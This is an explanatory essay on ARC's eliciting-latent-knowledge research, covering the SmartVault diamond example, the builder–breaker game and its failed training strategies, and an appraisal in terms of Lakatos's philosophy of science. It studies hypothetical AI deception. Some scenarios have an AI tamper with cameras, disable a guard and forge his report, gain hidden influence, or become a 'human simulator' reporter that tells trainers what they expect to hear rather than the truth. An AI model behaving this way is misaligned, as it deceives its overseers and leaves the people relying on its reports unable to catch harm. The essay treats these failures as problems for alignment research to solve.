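# ARC's builder–breaker search for a way to elicit latent knowledge: progress or perpetual patching?

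## The problem of eliciting latent knowledge and the builder–breaker game

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report honestly what it knows about the world, including facts that its human overseers cannot check. It is a problem in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people intend. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the problem, proposed a series of solutions and described, for each one, a situation in which it would fail. They thought this was a good way to make progress on a hard problem and invited others to join in, but researchers have disagreed ever since about whether it is.

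Paul Christiano and Mark Xu wrote for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that aims to align future machine-learning systems with human interests. ARC works mainly on theory, and it is not satisfied with an algorithm if it can tell a plausible story about how the algorithm would eventually break down. ARC also incubated ARC Evals, which is now METR, a separate nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do and studies whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the ELK report with Christiano and Xu, now works at METR.

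### The diamond and the camera

In the standard example, an owner keeps a diamond in a SmartVault, a building full of sensors, with machinery that can stop a thief if someone operates it cleverly enough. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the machinery well, so they train an AI to do it.

The core of this AI is a model called the predictor. Given the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, it predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People watch some of these predicted videos and say which ones look good, and another model learns to imitate their judgments. A search procedure then tries many action sequences and picks one whose predicted video scores well. People don't have to understand the actions, because they judge only how things look at the end.

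The weak point is that the search favours whatever makes the video look good. The AI can achieve that by guarding the diamond, but also by replacing it with a convincing fake or interfering with the camera. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) gives lay readers a version in which a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens. The human judges see a safe diamond, so training pushes the AI towards helping thieves do this. The AI doesn't have to be malicious for this to happen, because the search selects for how the video looks.

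Christiano and colleagues accept extra cameras as a precaution but don't rely on them, because a sophisticated enough plan might fool every sensor at once. They count a human guard as a sensor too. In the case that worries them most, the system incapacitates the guard and writes the guard's report itself. They also object that the owner would have to keep buying equipment to protect the diamond from the security system.

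Their alternative starts from the predictor. Suppose it correctly predicts that the camera will still show a diamond after a thief covers the lens. It could hardly get that right without somehow representing the covered lens. Information like this, which is in the predictor but never appears on the screen, is called "latent knowledge". If the owner could ask whether the diamond is still on the pedestal and get an honest answer, a "no" would be enough to reject the plan, even if the owner didn't know how the theft worked.

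To ask such questions, the owner adds a reporter, which is a second output on the same network that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions in ordinary language. Adding a reporter is easy, but it is hard to train one to give true answers about cases where its trainers cannot tell what is true.

### One round of the game

ARC's researchers describe their method as a game between a builder, who proposes ways to train the reporter, and a breaker, who looks for situations in which the training goes wrong. A round has five steps. Christiano and colleagues introduce the game with a round that begins with the simplest strategy they could think of, which they call the baseline.

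The builder first proposes training the reporter on easy cases, because people would often label the hard ones wrongly. In the easy cases, a weak AI runs the vault, using plans that anybody can follow by looking at the footage and the list of actions. It also attempts some tampering, but clumsily enough for everyone to notice. The builder trains the reporter on people's answers to questions about these episodes and hopes that it will keep answering honestly when the episodes become too complicated for people to follow. This hope has some basis, because the predictor has already inferred what is going on, and putting its conclusions into human language may be the most natural way to answer.

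Next the breaker describes a test case, a way the world might be in which the strategy could fail. Most facts about that world make no difference, and the breaker can leave them blank. Two have to be filled in: how the predictor works inside, and how the people who label the data reach their answers. In ARC's usual test case both work by inference in a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, where an arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends on the first. Each variable comes with a probability distribution given the variables that point to it, and multiplying these together gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

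P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

Inference means fixing the observed variables and working out the probabilities of the others. The predictor fixes the first part of the video and the actions, infers everything else, and reads off the second part. The human labeller sees both parts of the video and the actions, and infers everything else in a different net, one with familiar variables such as the diamond's location. If the predictor predicts a reassuring picture because a robber will tamper with the camera, the tampering must be represented somewhere in what it has inferred, though not necessarily in a form a person would recognize.

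In the third step, the builder says which reporter training should produce in this test case. This is the direct translator, which converts the predictor's variables into the human's variables and answers from those. Suppose the predictor has a variable for every point in space, recording what is there, while the human has one variable for where the diamond is, with values like "in the vault" and "in the robber's bag". The direct translator goes through the points, finds the diamond, and sets the human variable to match. Its answer does not depend on how good the picture looks. Christiano and colleagues admit that they cannot say in general what the correct conversion is, or even why there should always be one. They think they can do without a general account as long as the right answer is clear in the cases they use.

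In the fourth step, the breaker describes the human simulator, a bad reporter that the same training might produce instead. It takes only the video and the actions from the predictor, runs the human's own inference on them, and reports what a person would have concluded. The direct translator instead gives the answer that a person ought to believe.

The training data cannot distinguish the human simulator from the direct translator. Let *v* be what the labeller sees, the footage and the actions, and let *s* be the predictor's internal state. The human simulator computes H(*v*), the answer a person would give after seeing *v*. The direct translator computes T(*s*), the answer according to the predictor's own understanding. Each training label is H(*v*), because a person who saw *v* supplied it, so the human simulator matches every label. The direct translator also matches every label if the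 labellers were right, because then T(*s*) and H(*v*) are the same answer. Both reporters therefore have the same loss, the measure of error in training. They disagree only where a person watching would be fooled, and the builder left those cases out because nobody could label them.

Labelling errors make the builder's problem harder, because training then rewards the human simulator for copying the error and penalizes the direct translator for answering correctly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had earlier written about much the same difficulty, put more weight on such errors than ARC does. Christiano and colleagues mostly assume that the labels are correct. They think one could get the error rate low enough, for example by penalizing an answer only when people are confident that another is better, or by training an AI critic to point out how a label might be mistaken. They also expect any method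 that favours the direct translator on perfect data to tolerate a few mistakes. If 10,000 examples are enough to train the reporter, for instance, an error rate well below one in 10,000 should do no harm. Assuming correct labels helps the builder, but even then the baseline gives no reason to expect an honest reporter.

The builder can now only argue that the breaker's scenario is implausible, most obviously because no real neural network is a tidy Bayes net. Christiano and colleagues agree that real networks are messy and probably mix many ways of reasoning. But inference of roughly this kind is a plausible way to think about some parts of the world some of the time, and they see no reason why a method that works on messy predictors should fail on a neat one. They suspect that messiness might only delay the problem until models are larger. The breaker also doesn't have to rely on Bayes nets,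 since the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* mentions other test cases, such as a predictor that makes deductions from premises supplied by a neural network.

The breaker may not propose every reporter that fits the training data. A reporter that answers correctly except in 2022, when it says "banana", would fit if none of the data came from 2022. ARC excludes it because, ARC argues, ordinary techniques for keeping models simple would prevent it. The human simulator is a more serious problem because the rule it follows is simple and general, but wrong.

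So the breaker wins the round, although nobody has shown that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters bit by bit to reduce its loss, would settle on the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues say only that it is not obvious which reporter it would find. Under their rules that is enough, because the burden of argument falls on the builder. If the builder had shown that the scenario made no sense, the breaker would have had to come up with another. Instead, the builder must come up with a new strategy, and later in the same report Christiano and colleagues try better training data and then penalties on dishonest reporters.

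Players seldom spell any of this out in full. Like mathematicians writing an informal proof, they expect to be able to supply the details if asked. When a counterexample is hard to make precise, ARC treats that as a warning that the players' intuition goes beyond what their argument supports.

### What the breaker has to show

To win, the breaker must argue that the model gave a plainly bad answer while knowing better. It is not enough for the reporter to be vague or ignorant. Christiano and colleagues divide the breaker's argument into three claims.

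The model must understand the question. ARC thinks it is enough if the model can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what the words mean.

The reporter's answer must also be unambiguously wrong, which usually means that the question is about something concrete in the world and the case is a central one. For example, quickly swapping the diamond for a fake and running off with the original is a central case of theft. A breaker could not rely on a case where the diamond's atoms are replaced one at a time over many years, because that is not clearly theft.

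Finally, the model must know that its answer is wrong. The clearest sign is that it correctly predicts the visible consequences of an event while denying that the event happened. A model meets all three conditions if its predictor forecasts a picture of a diamond because it foresees a convincing fake, but its reporter says the diamond never moved.

ARC does not offer a formal definition of "know", only informal signs that a model knows where the diamond is. Something in the model's computation should reliably track the diamond's location, this tracking should improve the model's predictions, and the same thing should be at work in the disputed case. ARC leaves the rest to human judgement. This hardly matters for the baseline, since few people would deny that the predictor in the example knows about the fake. ARC expects serious disagreement about the meaning of "know" only once someone finds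 a strategy with no blatant failures, and would count getting that far as significant progress. Still, because the players themselves judge what the model knows, the game is less like mathematics than the comparison with proofs suggests.

ARC calls the problem "narrow ELK" when it is restricted to blatant failures. This restriction excludes borderline cases and questions that rest on a mistaken picture of the world. For example, if people who believe that miasma causes flu ask whether there was miasma at a party, no answer from the AI could be a convincing counterexample. ARC hopes that solving narrow ELK will be enough for safety, because an AI that keeps people alive and well, and tells them the truth about such mundane matters, would give them time to work out the harder questions themselves.

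### Why the worst case, and why at low cost

Two requirements make the game hard to win. A strategy must work in the worst case, however the learned model reasons, and it must be competitive, meaning that it can use only a little more computation than training the same system without it. Without the worst-case requirement, the baseline might be good enough, because real networks may in fact learn to translate.

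Christiano and colleagues would rather not depend on that "perhaps". They mainly fear that a method will work on AI systems at about the human level and fail soon afterwards, when there may be little time to find another. A method that relies on people seeing through an AI's plans could fail suddenly in this way. Experiments might give little warning, because today's models may be too weak to show the problem.

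ARC also has a practical reason for working in the worst case. It can reason about toy examples and reject a strategy as soon as someone thinks of one failure, without building a system and waiting for experimental results. Holden Karnofsky, who commented on a draft of the report, emphasized this advantage in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*. He thought that alignment theory has no natural feedback to tell researchers whether an insight matters, and that one could easily spend years on "fake progress". Rejecting an idea for any failure at least gives researchers regular feedback. ARC acknowledges that the approach may completely miss strategies that exploit some helpful structure in realistic models. Critics add that it never commits anyone to a prediction.

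People who expect alignment to go well in practice need not share ARC's urgency. According to the report, they tend to believe either that ELK will be easy, even for very capable systems, or that humanity can rely for a while on weaker AIs whose work people can check, and have those AIs help with what comes after. Christiano and colleagues do not claim to refute either belief, but they want a plan that doesn't depend on either one.

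ARC requires a solution to be competitive because it worries about incentives. If AI systems that choose plans nobody understands prove very effective, someone will be tempted to build them, and to skip any safety method that gives up much of the advantage. So ARC starts with an ordinary system, the "unaligned benchmark", and asks for a modified version that can also answer questions. The new version must take a similar amount of computation to train, run in similar time, and do its original job about as well when nobody is asking it anything. It must also never give an answer that it unambiguously knows to be worse than some other answer. Ideally, the extra computation would grow more slowly than the computation the benchmark uses.

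This rules out some tempting solutions. A developer could force the predictor to use only human concepts, which would make translation trivial, but it might then predict much less well than a system that could use any concepts that work. Or the developer could train AI assistants to teach people everything the predictor has learned, but that could take far more computation than training the predictor did.

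ARC would accept either of two endings to the game. One is a training strategy that appears to work on paper and for which nobody can find a counterexample despite trying hard. This would not prove the strategy safe, and it would still need to be tested in experiments. The other is a test case that defeats every algorithm anyone can think of and undermines the intuition that ELK ought to be possible at all. In December 2021 Christiano gave perhaps a 50 per cent chance that a worst-case solution exists, and a 25 per cent chance of major progress within a year that would qualitatively change the picture. Whether the game has reached either ending depends on who has been trying and for how long, and the rules set no limit on the number of rounds.

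## What would count as progress: Lakatos's tests and a search for an algorithm

A builder can keep proposing strategies for as long as a breaker can keep defeating them, so the number of rounds doesn't measure progress. Philosophers of science have argued over a similar problem. It is hard to tell whether scientists who revise a theory to cope with awkward evidence are learning something or only making excuses.

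The Hungarian-born philosopher Imre Lakatos (1922–1974) gave one influential account of what counts as progress in his 1970 essay *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, published in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*. His earlier study of counterexamples in mathematics is closer to what ARC does.

### Research programmes

Lakatos was arguing against a simple reading of Karl Popper, in which scientists should give up a theory once an experiment contradicts it. Scientists often keep such theories, and Lakatos thought they were often right to do so. Astronomers accepted Mercury's orbit as an anomaly for Newton's theory some eighty-five years before they took it to refute the theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), he thought the history of science was evidence against the simple rule, because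 the rule would make too many good scientists irrational.

Lakatos proposed judging a whole series of theories, which he called a research programme. The theories in a programme share a "hard core" of claims that its supporters have decided not to question. In Newton's programme, these are the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. A "protective belt" of other assumptions, such as how the atmosphere bends starlight, surrounds the core. If a planet isn't where the theory predicts, Newtonians change something in the belt rather than the laws.

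Since ingenious people can always save the core in this way, Lakatos put conditions on the changes. He considered a series of theories, each of which revises the one before to deal with some anomaly and keeps whatever had not been refuted. The series is theoretically progressive if each new theory predicts something unexpected given what was known before. It is empirically progressive if some of these predictions also come true. Lakatos called a series progressive if it was both, and degenerating otherwise.

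His account of Niels Bohr's early theory of the atom has examples of both kinds. Bohr's model of hydrogen could not account for a series of spectral lines that physicists attributed to hydrogen. He suggested that the lines came from ionized helium and predicted that they would appear in a tube of helium and chlorine with no hydrogen in it, which they did. When the physicist Alfred Fowler objected that the wavelengths were slightly off, Bohr replied that he had treated the nucleus as fixed, whereas the nucleus and the electron both move around their common centre of gravity. After Bohr corrected for this, Fowler conceded the point. In each case Bohr answered the objection with a new claim that others could check.

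Later, Bohr's formula for the spectra of two-atom molecules failed, and his followers replaced m² in it with m(m+1). The new formula fitted the data, but they had no other reason for the change. Lakatos called this "sadly ad hoc". He used "ad hoc" mainly for revisions that cover a known failure and predict nothing else, but also for those whose new predictions all turn out false. The latter happened in 1924 to a theory by Bohr, Hendrik Kramers and John Slater, in which energy was conserved only on average.

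Lakatos was more lenient about a programme as a whole. Each step had to add content, but predictions only had to come true every now and then. He also wanted the steps to belong together, because otherwise someone could tack an unrelated hypothesis onto a theory and claim the hypothesis's success as progress. He thought mature science consists of research programmes, unlike immature science, which consists of "a mere patched up pattern of trial and error".

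### Euler's formula and the hollow cube

The earlier study, Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (1963) and its sequels, is a dialogue between a teacher and a class. They are discussing Leonhard Euler's conjecture that every polyhedron, a solid with flat faces, satisfies

V − E + F = 2

where V is the number of corners, E the number of edges and F the number of faces. An ordinary cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

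The teacher offers a proof that goes back to Augustin-Louis Cauchy. The teacher imagines that the solid is hollow and made of thin rubber, cuts out one face and stretches the rest flat. This removes only one face, so it is enough to show that V − E + F = 1 for the flat network. Next, the teacher draws diagonals across the faces until they are all triangles. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total doesn't change. Finally, the teacher takes the triangles away one at a time. Each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or two edges, one corner and one face, so the total again stays the same. The last triangle has 3 corners, 3 edges and 1 face, and 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

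Then a pupil produces a cube with a smaller cubical hole inside it. The hole has its own corners, edges and faces, so each count doubles and the result is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. In real life, Simon Lhuilier found this counterexample about a year after Cauchy published the proof. He got the idea from a friend's mineral collection, where some crystals had other crystals inside them.

| Solid | V | E | F | V − E + F |
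|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 8 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Cube with a cubical hole inside | 16 | 24 | 12 | 4 |
| Cube with a smaller cube on top | 16 | 24 | 11 | 3 |
| Cylinder | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

One pupil wants to surrender, which means scrapping the conjecture, forgetting the proof and trying something radically different. Another pupil, Delta, says that the hollow cube is not a polyhedron, because a polyhedron is a surface and the hollow cube is two surfaces. Lakatos calls this monster-barring. Its flaw is that it works against any counterexample. When someone joins two pyramids along an edge and gets V − E + F = 3, Delta adds another clause to his definition. A classmate asks why he doesn't simply define a polyhedron as anything for which V − E + F = 2. That definition would make the conjecture impossible to refute but leave nothing to find out.

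Beta, a more reasonable pupil, accepts the counterexamples as exceptions and restricts the conjecture to polyhedra without cavities or tunnels, a method called exception-barring. When the teacher reminds him of the joined pyramids, he adds another exception. Then he retreats to convex solids, those with no dents or holes, where he feels safe. The teacher objects that Beta can't be sure the formula holds even there, and that he may have excluded many solids that obey it. Beta has also chosen his restriction without looking at the proof, so he doesn't know why the formula fails where it does.

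The teacher's method is lemma-incorporation. A lemma is an intermediate claim that a proof relies on. The teacher looks for the lemma that the counterexample violates and makes it a condition of the theorem. The hollow cube fails at the proof's first step, because it can't be stretched flat after one face is cut out. So the teacher calls a polyhedron "simple" if this can be done, and claims the formula only for simple polyhedra. This one condition, taken from the proof, replaces Beta's whole list, since it excludes the hollow cube, the joined pyramids and a picture frame, for which the total is 0.

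But a cube with a smaller cube on top is simple and has a total of 3. This time the second step fails. The small cube stands in the middle of the large cube's top face, so the rest of that face is a ring, and one cut across a ring doesn't divide it in two. The teacher adds a second condition, that any such cut must divide a face into two pieces.

Currie puts the method in logical notation. Let P*x* mean that *x* is a polyhedron, Q*x* that it satisfies Euler's formula, and P′*x* that everything the proof assumes is true of *x*. The original conjecture was

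∀*x* (P*x* → Q*x*)

and the improved theorem is

∀*x* (P′*x* → Q*x*)

Sometimes a counterexample violates none of the stated assumptions. A pupil claims this of the cylinder, which has three faces, two circular edges and no corners. Currie explains that the proof must then depend on a hidden lemma, and the next step is to find and state it.

### Where ARC's game is different

In ARC's game, the builder claims that a training strategy will produce the direct translator whatever the predictor is like inside. This claim corresponds to Euler's conjecture, the builder's reasons for it correspond to the proof, and the breaker's test case corresponds to the hollow cube.

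A builder would be monster-barring if they dismissed every awkward test case as "not a realistic network", or if they adjusted the meaning of "know" after each defeat until the reporter no longer counted as knowing better. A builder who claimed success only for models no cleverer than people would be exception-barring, and the worst-case standard rules that out. ARC normally surrenders, discarding the broken strategy and looking for another.

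This makes ARC a poor match for the degenerating programmes in Lakatos's history, whose supporters clung to a theory and kept making excuses for it. But the teacher in the dialogue also objects to surrender, because it wastes the proof. He remarks that Columbus didn't reach India but found something quite interesting. If ARC threw out one strategy after another without working out which assumption had failed, it could be accused of patched-up trial and error even though it had never defended a bad idea.

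ARC does protect the belief that ELK can be solved in the worst case. No number of failed strategies can contradict this belief, because it says that a good strategy exists, and the next one might work. Popper discussed claims of this kind in a passage that appears in Lakatos's *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, using the example of the philosopher's stone, a substance that can turn base metals into gold. Nobody could refute the claim that it exists, nobody ever verified it, and by Popper's time nobody believed it. He still thought that few such ideas had influenced science more.

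So Lakatos would not have objected to ARC's belief merely because it is irrefutable. He allowed scientists to keep a hard core as long as their work was progressing. But Newton's laws are a much more useful core, because an astronomer can calculate with them, while a builder who believes that a solution exists can conclude only that it is worth looking for one. ARC also protected its belief less than scientists protected Newton's laws. Christiano gave it only about even odds, and ARC had said what kind of test case would make it give the belief up.

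The other difference is that someone looking for an algorithm doesn't have to predict any observations. A builder could in principle win the game without saying anything about the networks that now exist. Lakatos's main test, the discovery of new facts, therefore doesn't apply here without changes.

Lakatos did allow theorists considerable freedom. On his account, Newton began with a single point-like planet going round a fixed, point-like sun. His own third law ruled this out, so he let both bodies move. Then he added more planets, gave them size, and let them pull on one another. He knew that the early versions were false, and he moved from one to the next mainly because of theoretical difficulties. Lakatos's 1970 essay calls it "dangerous methodological cruelty" to insist on a refutable reading of a programme's first versions, since decades may pass before they yield anything testable.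 It also credits programmes for the mathematics they stimulate, such as the calculus in Newton's case. ARC's use of toy examples and imaginary failures is respectable by this standard. Still, Newton could eventually compare his models with the real planets, while the only judges in ARC's game are its players.

### Three questions for each episode

With these differences allowed for, Lakatos's tests suggest three questions to ask of each episode in ARC's work.

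*Does the counterexample exclude a whole class of proposals, including ones nobody has made yet?* This test comes from the contrast between Beta's list and the teacher's condition. A counterexample that defeats one strategy because of a detail adds an item to a list, while one that identifies a faulty assumption defeats every strategy that relies on it. The human simulator does fairly well on this test, even in the first round of the game, because it also defeats any proposal that only collects more labels from the same people. If later counterexamples only repeat the point against slightly different strategies, that is a sign of patching.

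*Did the episode produce results that would stand even if nobody ever solved ELK?* Lakatos was willing to credit a programme for its discoveries even after scientists had abandoned it. Baskent (2012), in *A Formal Approach to Lakatosian Heuristics*, includes opening new fields of inquiry among the things counterexamples can do. For ARC, such a result might be a theorem, an algorithm useful for something else, or a method that other researchers take up. Given the warning about tacking, a good result counts in favour of the search only if the search led to it, rather than the same people happening to produce it on the side.

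*Did anyone commit in advance to a claim that could have failed?* Lakatos was trying to relax an older, stricter form of this test, which required an honest scientist to name beforehand the experiment that would make them give up the theory. He let scientists carry on after a failure, but he still wanted each new theory to include a claim that might be false. ARC could meet this test without an experiment, by stating a mathematical conjecture that someone might disprove or by betting on whether one method will beat another. A probability is a weaker commitment. Christiano's odds on major progress within a year were a real forecast, but neither outcome would have embarrassed him much. It also matters whether the claim held up. Bohr, Kramers and Slater proposed a theory that could be tested and it failed, which is better than taking no risk but is not a success.

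An episode may do well on one question and badly on another. A counterexample can be very general but have no use outside ELK, and an experiment can produce a useful tool without bringing a worst-case solution any closer. Adding the answers up into a single score would therefore be a mistake.

Nobody seems to have published an appraisal of ARC in Lakatos's terms, so the questions and answers here are this report's own, not Lakatos's or ARC's. The nearest thing is a post on the forum LessWrong, *AGI definitional chaos and diagnostic*, which treats the lack of an agreed definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a symptom of a degenerating research programme. That argument is about people who keep changing their target to suit whatever current systems do. ARC's target in 2021 was unusually specific, so the diagnosis doesn't apply to ELK without a separate argument.

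### No time limit

Paul Feyerabend, a philosopher at Berkeley and a friend of Lakatos's, criticised the scheme in *Consolations for the Specialist*, an essay in the same volume as Lakatos's. He argued that it has no practical force because it never obliges anyone to abandon a programme. A degenerating programme may recover later, so its supporters can always ask for more time, and Lakatos gives no rule for when to refuse.

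Lakatos's own examples make the objection harder to dismiss. The kinetic theory, which explains heat by the motion of atoms, lagged behind its rival for decades, then overtook it in 1905 by explaining Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a fluid. Under a strict time limit, scientists might have abandoned the theory before then.

Lakatos accepted that there is no "instant rationality", but denied that anything goes. Choosing between two versions of the same programme is often routine, because the later one explains more and experiments can support it. A whole programme loses only to a rival that explains its successes and goes further. Supporters of the losing programme may try to revive it, but if sustained effort fails, the contest is over, and people can see in hindsight which experiment decided it. Meanwhile, ad hoc explanations meant to save the old programme should be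 rejected as unscientific.

Feyerabend could still ask how long "sustained" is, and Lakatos could not specify a length of time. The two planned to debate this in a joint book. Motterlini (2013) recounts that Feyerabend's half became *Against Method*, and that Lakatos died in February 1974 before writing his reply. In *Method or Madness?*, one of Lakatos's former students later examined whether Lakatos's methodology could be rescued from "epistemological anarchism".

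Feyerabend seems to be right that people can't use these standards to decide when to abandon a programme. But those deciding whether to join or fund one can still use them to judge what it has achieved by a given date. Lakatos's comparison with a rival programme is less useful for judging ARC than it was for physics. Most other researchers who want honest answers from AI systems test their methods on existing models and don't require them to work in the worst case, so they could succeed by their own standard without solving ARC's problem.

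## The 2021 report: better training data, then penalties on dishonest reporters

Paul Christiano was already playing both builder and breaker before the ELK report named the roles. He would think of a way to align an AI, look for a plausible story in which it led to disaster, and then look for a method that would avoid that disaster. By 2021 he had worked through three methods this way, and the ELK report begins roughly where the last one failed.

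### Human feedback, amplification and a story that contradicted itself

Christiano started with plain human feedback, which is how the SmartVault works, and it can fail in much the same way. In his scenario, the AI finds a plan that acquires influence in ways none of its human raters could spot, then uses that influence to make the cameras show a false scene that looks better than any real future. He didn't know whether this would ever happen, but he rejected the method because nothing in the scenario contradicted what he knew about the world.

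The next method, iterated amplification, gives the raters AI assistants. People break a hard question into easier ones, the assistants answer those, and training then produces a better assistant that imitates the people and assistants working together. In *Inaccessible Information*, Christiano (2020) explained why he expected this method to fail eventually. He calls a fact accessible if people can check it, or if the simplest model that predicts checkable facts also outputs it. Alice's next words are accessible because people can wait and hear them, but her thoughts may not be, even if a model represents them in detail to predict her words.

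Amplification only reaches knowledge that people can put together from small steps. But a model might learn its picture of the world by gradient descent on a huge quantity of video, and that process may be impossible to divide into pieces for assistants. The picture would still be useful, for example to predict what code is running on a computer that no camera can see. People who refused to use it would lose out to competitors, but using it would again mean choosing plans they couldn't check.

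The same essay contains an earlier version of the human simulator. Christiano imagines a model M that predicts accessible facts, and a more complex model M* that also explains what M has worked out. Training might instead produce a model he labels BAD, which replaces every question with the question of which answer would make the trainer happiest. BAD needs only this substitution, while M* needs machinery for putting M's knowledge into words. Once M understands its trainers well enough, BAD passes whatever checks they think of.

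Christiano's third method, imitative generalization, was meant to get at knowledge that amplification can't reach. It searches for a description of the world, *z*, that people find believable and that also helps them predict the data. In symbols, it looks for the *z* that maximizes

log P(*z*) + Σ log P(*y* | *x*, *z*)

Here P(*z*) is how plausible people find the description *z*, and P(*y* | *x*, *z*) is the probability that people using it would assign to the correct label *y* for an example *x*. Suppose that every husky in a set of training photographs is standing on snow. A neural network might learn that a white lower half means "husky". The description "a large fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" fits the photographs equally well, and people find it much more believable, so it scores higher in the search. People can then use it to label a husky on grass.

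To break this, Christiano imagined an AI whose best model of the world is a simulation of atoms, with an easy way to read the recorded video off the atoms. People who adopted the model could predict the video without knowing which atoms make up a person or a camera. Adding that information would make *z* longer, and therefore less probable, without improving any prediction, so the search would leave it out. People would then have a model that predicted the video very well, but they couldn't use it to find out whether anyone had hacked the camera.

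When Christiano filled in the details, he found that the story was impossible, because no computer can run a detailed physical simulation of a world that includes the same computer running the simulation. The story therefore did not yet count against imitative generalization. In his revised version, the AI would have to think about some of the world in a rough, high-level way, but it could still use concepts that were more basic than ours, or simple but alien. The video would still be easy to read off, but the human concepts would still be missing.

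So breakers patch too. By Lakatos's standard this was a good patch, because the atoms were never essential. The problem arises because a model can predict the data without containing human concepts, and the repaired story assumes only that and applies to many more models. But the rules favor the breaker, since one failure rules out a training method, while a failed story can be revised and tried again. The repaired story is also harder to attack, because "alien but simpler" is much less specific than the complete simulation of physics in which Christiano found a contradiction.

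### Labels that a person watching would get wrong

The baseline strategy failed because its labels came from people watching the video, and the human simulator predicts what they would say. The obvious remedy is to find cases where a viewer would be wrong but someone else knows the truth. Christiano and colleagues try three ways of doing this.

ARC begins by having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the episode. Suppose the camera has a hundred software vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and exploits number 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them and concludes that nothing is wrong. The operator labels the episode as tampering. A reporter that copies the observer now gets the answer wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

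The breaker answers with a better simulator. The observer would still understand the operator's trick if somebody explained it, so the breaker imagines a reporter that uses only human concepts but applies them much more thoroughly, checking all hundred vulnerabilities. No reporter could do this perfectly, because the possibilities multiply too fast. For instance, if the operator encrypted a message, an observer might need an astronomical amount of time to decipher it. The breaker therefore settles for a reporter that reasons as well as it can with the human model.

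This reporter will miss some of the operator's tricks, but only ones that the direct translator also misses. If the predictor correctly forecasts a normal picture after the tampering, it must have worked out which vulnerability the operator used, and then the reporter can work it out too. If the predictor misses the trick, so does the direct translator. No training example therefore favours honesty any more. The two reporters give different answers only later, when the AI finds an attack that relies on something people don't know, such as an odd fact about transistors that lets a harmless-looking sequence of operations corrupt the computer's memory.

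The builder could then try to teach people about transistors. In the second strategy, AI assistants help people run experiments, consider new hypotheses and improve their understanding of the world, which Christiano and colleagues call "doing science". The assistants would come from methods like iterated amplification or debate (in which AIs argue in front of a human judge). These methods have many unsolved problems, but the report assumes that they all work and that the assistants are honest. These assumptions favor the builder, which makes the counterexample more interesting.

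The counterexample is that gradient descent may be a cheaper way to learn than science. Training a successor to AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, might cost far less than training a system that could also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. Because a solution has to be competitive, people can learn only as much as the budget allows. The breaker's new reporter reasons with the best human-understandable model that anyone could develop within that budget, and it fails when an attack uses something outside that model.

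This is weaker than the previous counterexample because it depends on a comparison of resources that nobody had made. A builder could answer it by showing that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can with similar resources. Christiano and colleagues allow for this, but they don't see how the builder would refute a breaker who just said "no" whenever someone asked whether people could learn a given fact. That fairly describes where the burden of proof lies, but it also means the breaker can win this round without any specific knowledge of science or gradient descent.

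Gradient descent is good at finding models, so the third strategy proposes that people adopt the models it finds. It uses imitative generalization to search for the change to the human model that most improves people's predictions, within the budget for training the original AI. Ideally the new model would add a lot of detail about transistors without changing what "diamond" and "robber" mean. But the model that predicts best may not include diamonds or robbers at all, or it may keep the words and change what they refer to, which is worse if nobody notices. People using it could predict every pixel of the video without being able to say whether the diamond was in the room.

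Christiano and colleagues don't think this is hopeless. They compare it to aliens giving us the program that simulates our universe, along with the software that turns the simulation into video. Discovering the program's rules ourselves might have taken tens of thousands of years, but given the program, we might find the people and tables in it within a few years. The right correspondence might be obvious once we had it. But they want to describe how people would recognize it for any model, and they can't. They conclude that they are "back to square one": they have a model that makes excellent predictions but don't know how to ask it about diamonds.

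### Ontology identification

An ontology here is the set of concepts someone uses to describe the world. Christiano and colleagues use "ontology identification" for the problem of working out how an AI's concepts correspond to human ones when the AI reasons by inference in a probabilistic model.

The usual example is an AI that thinks in atoms while people think in solid objects, but ARC doubts that the real mismatch will be so simple. An AI might also use principles about how ideas spread to forecast how a society will develop, without representing what any individual believes. ARC worries most about models whose concepts are neither higher-level nor lower-level than ours, and might not look like concepts to us at all. As evidence that this could happen, it cites language models, in which people could recognize only some of the internal structure.

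ARC was unsure how much of ELK this covered, and said it might be half of the remaining difficulty or a twentieth. Another part of ELK concerns what ARC calls learned optimization. To make its forecasts, a predictor might train a smaller model, which could have latent knowledge that the outer reporter can't translate. The reporter would have to solve ELK again for the inner model, and might end up with a human simulator instead. ARC put this problem off because it thought it would be hard to work on without a solution to the simpler case.

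Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older alignment organization, had been interested in ontology identification for years. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge this and say their main contribution is to discuss the problem more precisely.

### Why look inside the reporter?

After this the builder stops looking for better data. The human simulator and the direct translator can give the same answers to every training question, so the builder needs a reason to prefer one that doesn't depend on those answers. Christiano and colleagues add a penalty, which machine-learning researchers call a regularizer, to the quantity that training minimizes:

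total loss = error on the training questions + λ × penalty

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the labels contain no mistakes, both reporters have the same error, so the one with the smaller penalty has the lower total loss for any positive λ. The builder has to find a penalty that is always smaller for the direct translator.

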